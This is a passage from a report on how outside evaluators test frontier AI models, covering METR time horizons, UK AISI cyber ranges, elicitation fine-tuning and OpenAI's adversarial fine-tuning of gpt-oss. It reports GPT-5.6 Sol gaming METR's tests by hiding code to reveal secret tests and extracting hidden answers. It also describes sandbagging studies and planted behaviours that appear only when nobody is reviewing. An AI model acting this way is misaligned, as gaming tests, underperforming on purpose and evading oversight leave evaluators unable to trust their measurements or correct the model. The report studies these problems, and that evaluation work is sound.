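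The FDA could judge antidepressant trials without knowing how to make the drugs, or even how they work. The companies had randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce was probably due to the drug. But reanalyzing a trial can't recover data the trial never recorded or make up for patients it never enrolled.

An AI evaluator could similarly check whether the rollouts that a developer's grader marked as successes really solved the task. The evaluator would need enough rollouts, chosen in a way the developer can't bias, but wouldn't need to be able to train a frontier model.

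### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated it was too high. In the original design, the software could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA still contained the old figure. The FAA had delegated review of that assessment to Boeing.

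MCAS responded to one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel convened by the FAA found that the agency had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to independently assess Boeing's certification work on it.

The FAA had the legal power to refuse approval, and it employed aviation engineers. Its reviewers did not need to have built an airliner to see that a movement four times larger, triggered by a single sensor, called for a new analysis, but they did need to know about the change. AI evaluators run a similar risk when they test an early checkpoint and the developer then trains the model further or changes its safeguards. Even if their results were correct for that checkpoint, they may be wrong for the version that people use.

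### What a reviewer needs in place of building experience

The three successful reviewers did not have all the same advantages, and AI evaluators lack several of them.

| | NRC | JASON | FDA | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Applicants must provide it | The government arranged access | Applicants must provide it | Developers provide it by agreement |
| Own methods | Own reactor and accident codes | Criticism of the laboratories' methods | Own statistical analyses | Own tests, mostly of finished models |
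| Accepted theory | Reactor physics | Physics of metals and radioactive decay | Statistics of randomised trials | Little that predicts a model's behaviour from its training |
| Relevant experience | Nuclear engineers, some from industry | Physicists, some with weapons experience | Doctors and statisticians, some from industry | Researchers, some from frontier developers |
| Power to withhold approval | Yes | No | Yes | No |

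AI evaluators resemble the regulators most in their staff and methods. For example, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and evaluators have designed tests that developers rely on.

None of the evaluators introduced at the start of this report can stop a release. JASON's experience suggests that a reviewer can reach a sound judgement without that power, which matters more for getting missing evidence. An applicant who needs the NRC's approval has a strong reason to answer its questions, whereas the weapons laboratories could leave some of JASON's requests unfulfilled for years.

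The lack of accepted theory is harder to fix by law or contract. An NRC reviewer who has never built a reactor can reject a calculation that violates conservation of energy, because that law holds for every reactor. AI researchers have scaling laws that forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not whether a given set of RL environments will teach a model to deceive its users. Builders can partly fill this gap with experience from earlier training runs, so the argument that only builders can judge is stronger for AI than for reactors.

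The FDA's example suggests that good experiments can partly make up for weak theory. AI evaluators can run far more trials on a model than any drug company can run on patients, and can change one thing at a time. Unlike a drug, however, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

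## Testing the finished model from outside

Outside evaluators have had the most practice testing claims about what a model can do, because they can get most of the evidence from the finished model. An evaluator can find out whether a model can break into a computer network without knowing how the developer trained it.

### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts with tasks of known difficulty. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and software can score them. This makes the comparison between humans and models fair, but the tasks leave out much of what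 makes real work hard.

The evaluator then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results, so that it can work through many steps. A poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model score badly. METR therefore tries scaffolds on a small development set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the larger test set. The choice of software can still affect the scores. When METR (2026) switched from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI, two of the five models it compared did slightly worse on the same tasks.

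To test for dangerous skills, the evaluator also needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biology and cybersecurity evaluators models both with and without safety mitigations. Some evaluators could also read the chain of thought, which might show that a model was underperforming on purpose.

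METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Software and people then search the transcripts for reward hacks, in which the model gets the score without doing the task, and several reviewers settle the doubtful cases. They also check whether the model ran out of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair.

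### METR's time horizons

METR summarises the results by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that h is two hours and β is 1. The model then has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Because h and β fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) notes in a discussion of the method's limitations that a model can get better at very hard tasks and have its 80% horizon go down.

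When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in these estimates. Even without the mistake, the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval for Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when it revised its test suite.

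Long tasks are the main weakness. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR publishes its data and analysis code, so others can check its work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty barely rises. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,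 allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's horizon, though safety decisions usually concern a single model.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a different objection, that growth in a model's time horizon may not carry over to other work if it comes from training on the skills METR tests. When the essay was written, only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most. They were mainly hacking challenges and machine-learning engineering, and developers train their models for these skills. The essay doesn't claim that they do so to improve their results on METR's chart.

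### The UK institute's simulated networks

UK AISI began with short hacking puzzles, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Solving separate puzzles doesn't show that a model can carry out the many connected steps of an attack on a company, so the institute built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test this. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,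 Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint in April. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier one had not solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gave the newer checkpoint to its partners too, so the April result was out of date for some users within weeks.

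Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. The institute tried to fix part of this in its next range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The range has endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and no deliberately planted route in. The model has to recover the hashed (scrambled) password of the administrator account that controls the research network.

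AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The Zero Energy range took five months to build. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, said he and his colleagues had expected models to struggle with it for far longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

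The institute disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models still had no login details, but they started closer to the goal than the designers intended. The test also had no human defenders, and the institute had turned off one of Windows' protections against password theft because it didn't work well in the simulation. The result is good evidence that these models can devise new attacks on a defended network, but we can infer little from it about whether they could get past a competent security team.

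These ranges are probably the clearest case of outsiders matching or leading developers. Designing a realistic network to attack takes knowledge of network security, which a government can get from its own cyber agency. Experience training language models doesn't help much. Developers also rely on outside tests besides METR's time horizon. OpenAI used SecureBio's virology test to supplement its own evaluations of GPT-5, and the GPT-5.5 system card describes SecureBio's testing of two pre-release checkpoints.

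### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In November 2025, METR's method gave a usable answer for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. The same method failed on another OpenAI model seven months later.

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used an API (a connection for querying the model from a program) to access the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. It could also read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was good access by the standards of outside testing, although it didn't include the weights or the training data.

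METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
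|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating run as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that determine where the curve falls to 50%. The lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

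METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was assessing. The trend is a reasonable guide to a typical new model, but it can't show whether a particular model has departed from it, which is what a reader would most want to know.

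The evaluation focused more on capability than alignment, but METR also considered the misbehaviour it saw and internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such overt cheating and concealment, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Testing before release can't show whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour well, and METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

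OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the staff were checking for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, the outputs of an unreleased model are confidential, so an evaluator who finds something alarming before release needs the company's permission to publish it.

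### How long evaluators had

The next table gives published testing periods for models released since February 2025. The last row comes from NPR. The others come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that miclchen researched with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
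| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
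| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These rows may not be typical, because many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. None of the testing periods in the table is that long, although METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

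Short access periods limit what evaluators can attempt. SecureBio had agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra, got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop. METR needs more than four business days for one time-horizon measurement, even when everything goes well.

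Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. The developer sets the release date, so greater skill would not give evaluators more time. Testing after release removes the deadline, but customers already have the model by the time evaluators find any danger.

### What the runs cost

Running a long task can cost only a few hundred dollars. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would cost about $2,000.

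OpenAI's researchers use more than this every day. In October 2026, the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used about $23,000, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An evaluator could afford the Zero Energy runs but would struggle to learn as much as a whole research department using the model at that rate. Free use of developers' models makes testing cheaper for some evaluators, but it also makes it harder for them to be independent.

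Building the tests takes more work than running them. Zero Energy took five months of expert work to build and was no longer difficult the first time the institute ran it on the newest models. Comparing models with humans also takes more work as tasks get longer. Timing three people on each of the 26 long tasks that lack measured times would take METR more than 600 hours of skilled work, even if every task took only eight hours and nobody failed.

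### Test tasks and real work

Developers can watch their models do real jobs, where the results are less impressive than the time horizons. OpenAI reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

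Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that an AI can finish. METR partly anticipated this. Its tasks suit someone new to the project, and it had found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. So the two kinds of figure don't contradict each other, but a reader who took an 11-hour horizon to mean 11 hours of a researcher's job would be badly misled.

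Outsiders can get some evidence of this kind from their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its own tests. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People have to score such tasks by hand, which is slow when there is little time before a release.

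### How close outside testers are to being peers

Outside testers come closest to being peers when they reach a result by their own method. UK AISI's cyber ranges and METR's time horizons differ from developers' own tests and have different weaknesses. Outside testers can also reproduce a developer's result if they have the same model version, scaffold and tasks. OpenAI's Codex guide helped with the scaffold, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurements on its researchers' daily work.

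Evaluators have a mixed record of finding evidence that the developer did not offer. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits by reading its own transcripts, but it learned about incidents inside OpenAI only because OpenAI told it. Evaluators have been good at spotting conclusions that don't follow, including their own. For example, METR did not just publish the 11.3 hours that its usual rule gave. But it could not replace OpenAI's benchmark scores with its own measurement when it had to decide whether the model was safe enough by OpenAI's standard.

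More time, harder tasks and better access would fix most of this, and evaluators can use them without ever having trained a frontier model. But a model can have abilities that no prompt or scaffold brings out, perhaps because it performs worse when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators may have to train the model further themselves to look for those abilities.

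## Fine-tuning a model to find its full capabilities, and the compute this takes

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester hasn't found the right prompt, tools or amount of computing time. Evaluators call the effort to rule out the second explanation "elicitation".

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. One successful reasonable prompt proves that the model possesses the capability, but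 failed prompts can't rule it out because a better one may exist, so a score from prompting is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Small details of a prompt can affect how well a model answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. They also worry that a model might deliberately hide its abilities, or that a company might hide the model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

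### How elicitation fine-tuning works

In elicitation fine-tuning, an evaluator trains the model further to bring out abilities that prompting may have missed. The simpler version uses supervised examples. Suppose a model does badly when asked to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The evaluator collects protocols with known mistakes and sets some aside for the final test. Experts write good answers for the others. The training software then adjusts the weights, as in pretraining, to make the experts' words more probable. It usually goes through the examples several times.

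The evaluator then tests the model on the protocols it set aside. If the score jumps after training on ten examples, the model could probably already find such mistakes, because ten examples contain too little information to teach much biology. If the score barely moves, the evaluator has more evidence that the model lacks the ability, but not proof, because the examples may have been poor or the training settings wrong.

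Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade the model's answers, but it doesn't need expert answers. It can find methods that no expert would have written down, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance falls to 0.6%, so most batches of 64 contain nothing to reinforce. Evaluators can first train the model on imperfect examples, which may raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

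### Password-locked models

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models they know have hidden abilities. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

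For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one subset of problems also unlocked performance on other subsets, and could unlock abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only weak examples but could recognise good answers, simple reinforcement learning recovered most of the performance, as long as the examples were not too weak.

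Fine-tuning didn't always work. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, the model's score improved but stayed well below its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Training on answers from a weaker model also left performance below the ceiling, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of its human teachers.

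These models were small, and the researchers had deliberately hidden the abilities with brief training. A frontier model might hide an ability in a way that is harder to undo. In more recent experiments on models trained to underperform, such as those in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers still treat supervised fine-tuning as a strong way to recover the models' abilities.

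### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

If a model improves after fine-tuning, the evaluator needs to know whether the training revealed an existing ability or created a new one. An ability that appears only after a month of training poses little danger if customers can use the model only through a chat window, because they can't retrain it. It poses more danger if someone might steal the weights or the developer plans to publish them.

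In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained only a few randomly chosen weights in a model. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even tens of thousands of weights are a tiny share of a model with billions. A hundred numbers seem too few to hold a new skill, so most of the skill was probably already in the model.

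*Bits That Count* (2026) addresses the same question by measuring how much information a model learns from its training examples and can apply to new ones. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one to a similar level. The researchers checked this in controlled experiments that varied whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

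The results of a long reinforcement learning run are harder to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a range of cases. At one end, the model already gives good answers often enough for training to amplify them, even if they are rare. Further along, training changes how the model searches, and it finds solutions it would practically never have reached before. At the far end, the model needs new information or tools. Reinforcement learning can fall at several points on this range, so knowing that an evaluator used it isn't enough to tell whether the training elicited a capability or created one.

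*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports evidence against the common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it can already do. After training, the model solved more problems from recent mathematics competitions even when it got many tries at each, which greater consistency alone wouldn't explain. But the method relied on the model having some underlying ability to do the harder training task. For a safety decision, it is often more useful to know whether someone with a given budget could get the model to do the dangerous thing than whether training created the ability.

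Fine-tuning can also reveal what a model tends to do. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first made five models that misbehaved, for instance by leaving out clear dangers, only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. The researchers then trained both groups on obvious examples of the bad behaviour, letting only a fraction of the trainable weights change. This exposed the hidden behaviour, because the models that had it picked it up in other situations faster than their controls did.

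Kane and colleagues also tried a behaviour that nobody had planted. Other researchers had used a large search to find prompts that made an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) claim to have run code it had not run. The search had found no prompts that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the added weights, the model's false claims about running code reached 64% of their level when all the added weights were trained. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero.

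An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but does have to guess roughly what the behaviour is. The auditor also has to choose how many weights to train, because training too few teaches the model nothing and training too many can teach it any behaviour. Kane and colleagues tested the method on models with 8 to 35 billion parameters and did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method is a promising addition to an auditor's tools, but it is not yet a sound basis for a release decision.

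### OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safety training, and OpenAI can't withdraw the downloaded copies. So before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch could still bring gpt-oss to the level of capability OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at this level can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, strong software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect dangerous training data, and at least a million dollars to spend on chips.

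The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions. The training data included public question sets, OpenAI's own biology data, and laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. In early experiments, the model had fallen furthest short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

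The fine-tuned model did much better than the original on many biology tests. Most of the improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser. It still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. On SecureBio's tests, the two models scored roughly the same on average.

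For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. The model could browse the web, so they blocked websites containing solutions. Its score on harder challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it could not complete any of five simulated attacks on networks. Supervised training on another model's successful attempts didn't help, and letting the model pick the best of several next steps helped only a little.

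The model often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools or giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already given it a lot of reinforcement learning on general tasks, so a little more on hacking made little difference. This suggests that an outside evaluator might gain little by retraining a model on skills its developer has already worked hard on. The gain could be larger for skills the developer has avoided or suppressed, as the biology results indicate.

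The result was still only an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They also did not put back the documents on dangerous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. An attacker with larger training sets, better tools or those documents might get further.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that releasing it would not advance dangerous capabilities much. Its researchers had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so those models probably seemed less capable than an attacker could make them. The comparison is therefore unlikely to have understated how much gpt-oss would add. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could gradually make dangerous abilities available to everyone.

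### Why outsiders reviewed this work instead of repeating it

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. OpenAI said the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise not commonly available outside the major AI companies. It thought outsiders would probably not learn much about the worst case by repeating them, and could use their time better by looking for gaps.

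If an evaluator with weaker training software had failed to make gpt-oss dangerous, a better-equipped attacker might still have succeeded. But OpenAI would have learned something about the many attackers who are no better equipped than a specialist nonprofit. People with different ideas could also have succeeded where OpenAI failed, and one success would have overturned its conclusion.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data. According to METR (2025), they also saw transcripts from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had already tried the method. They could ask the researchers questions in a one-hour session. OpenAI considered a recommendation in scope if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data the company could obtain.

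OpenAI changed its experiments in response to METR's review. METR recommended training on data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in protocols, and OpenAI added its protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. METR also asked for more checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated how well models did, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. ProtocolQA was especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

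The reviewers made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It rejected a recommendation to stop using ProtocolQA in deciding whether a model had reached High, replying that the test was imperfect but measured something its other tests missed.

METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's answer to another question, about what score would count as High. OpenAI first described its decision as holistic. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. So METR could help improve the evidence but couldn't check whether the conclusion followed from it. OpenAI also had METR remove a comparison between the final paper and the draft from its published review,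 because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

The reviewers found weaknesses in the method, and SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, but neither tried to do the fine-tuning independently. As a middle course, OpenAI could have run its own training software on tasks and settings that an evaluator chose. The evaluator would not have needed the software or the chips, but it would have had to trust OpenAI to run the training as agreed.

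### How much computing a test needs

People measure the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are called active parameters. Processing a token takes two FLOP per active parameter, one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the result to a running total.

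Training on a token takes about six. The software does the same forward calculation and then works backwards through the model twice over, once to find how the error depends on the activations and once to find how it depends on the weights. Each of these costs about as much as the forward calculation. So, for N active parameters and D tokens,

generation ≈ 2 × N × D FLOP

training ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP

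TheLLM compute estimates below are for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with about 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. They are illustrative because the amounts of data and the chip speeds are assumed. The supervised test uses 100 million tokens, for example 10,000 expert answers of 10,000 tokens each. The reinforcement learning test uses a million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each, perhaps 500 attempts at each of 2,000 tasks. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour.

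| Work | Tokens | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 100 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 |
| Generating the rollouts | 30 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 to 18,750 |
| Training on the rollouts | 30 billion | 9 × 10²¹ | 6,250 |
| Reinforcement learning in total | | 1.2 × 10²² | 8,300 to 25,000 |

The table assumes a training speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 40% of the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100 chip. Generation is often much less efficient, because a model writes one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. The low figure for generation assumes the same speed as training, and the high figure assumes a ninth of that speed.

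Some of these assumptions are optimistic. Training a model of this kind across many chips can easily be slower than assumed, and at 15% of the maximum speed, the high total would be about 35,000 GPU-hours. The formulas also leave out the compute for comparing each token with earlier ones, which could add tens of percent for rollouts this long. Chips may sit idle while the model waits for a web page or a slow command, and grading the attempts with another AI model would take more compute. The biggest addition would probably be failed runs, since few teams get the settings for reinforcement learning right the first time.

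Even so, the supervised test takes little compute, and some useful tests take even less. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people need only dozens of examples and a few minutes to undo current methods of making models resist harmful training.

The reinforcement learning test is expensive, but a well-funded evaluator could afford it. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, one run would cost about $25,000 to $75,000. The hypothetical attacker in the gpt-oss study could pay for more than a dozen such runs with a million dollars. So the price of GPU time alone doesn't explain why outsiders couldn't have repeated that study, especially as gpt-oss is a much smaller model.

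### Memory

The chips must also hold all the model's parameters, including the inactive ones. A common way of fine-tuning the whole model uses 16 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold its gradient. Four hold a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't erase very small changes. The last eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which the software uses to decide how far to move the weight.

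Training all the weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes 16 trillion bytes of memory, which fills 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A method called LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, so they fit on 25 chips. Servers usually contain eight chips, so an evaluator would use at least 32. These figures are minimums because both methods also need memory for activations and the text being processed.

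LoRA also saves some compute because the software doesn't have to calculate gradients for the frozen weights. This cuts training from about six operations per active parameter to four. But the small added weights can't always absorb as much as full fine-tuning can. The method in *Bits That Count* can predict when they will fall short.

The number of chips also determines how long the test takes. The reinforcement learning example would take two to five days on 200 chips running without a break, or eight to 30 days with LoRA on 32 chips. Evaluators have sometimes had only three or four working days with a new model, so a single run could take the whole testing period even for an evaluator that owned 200 chips. A supervised test would fit if the evaluator had prepared the examples beforehand.

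### A useful test and a developer's whole effort

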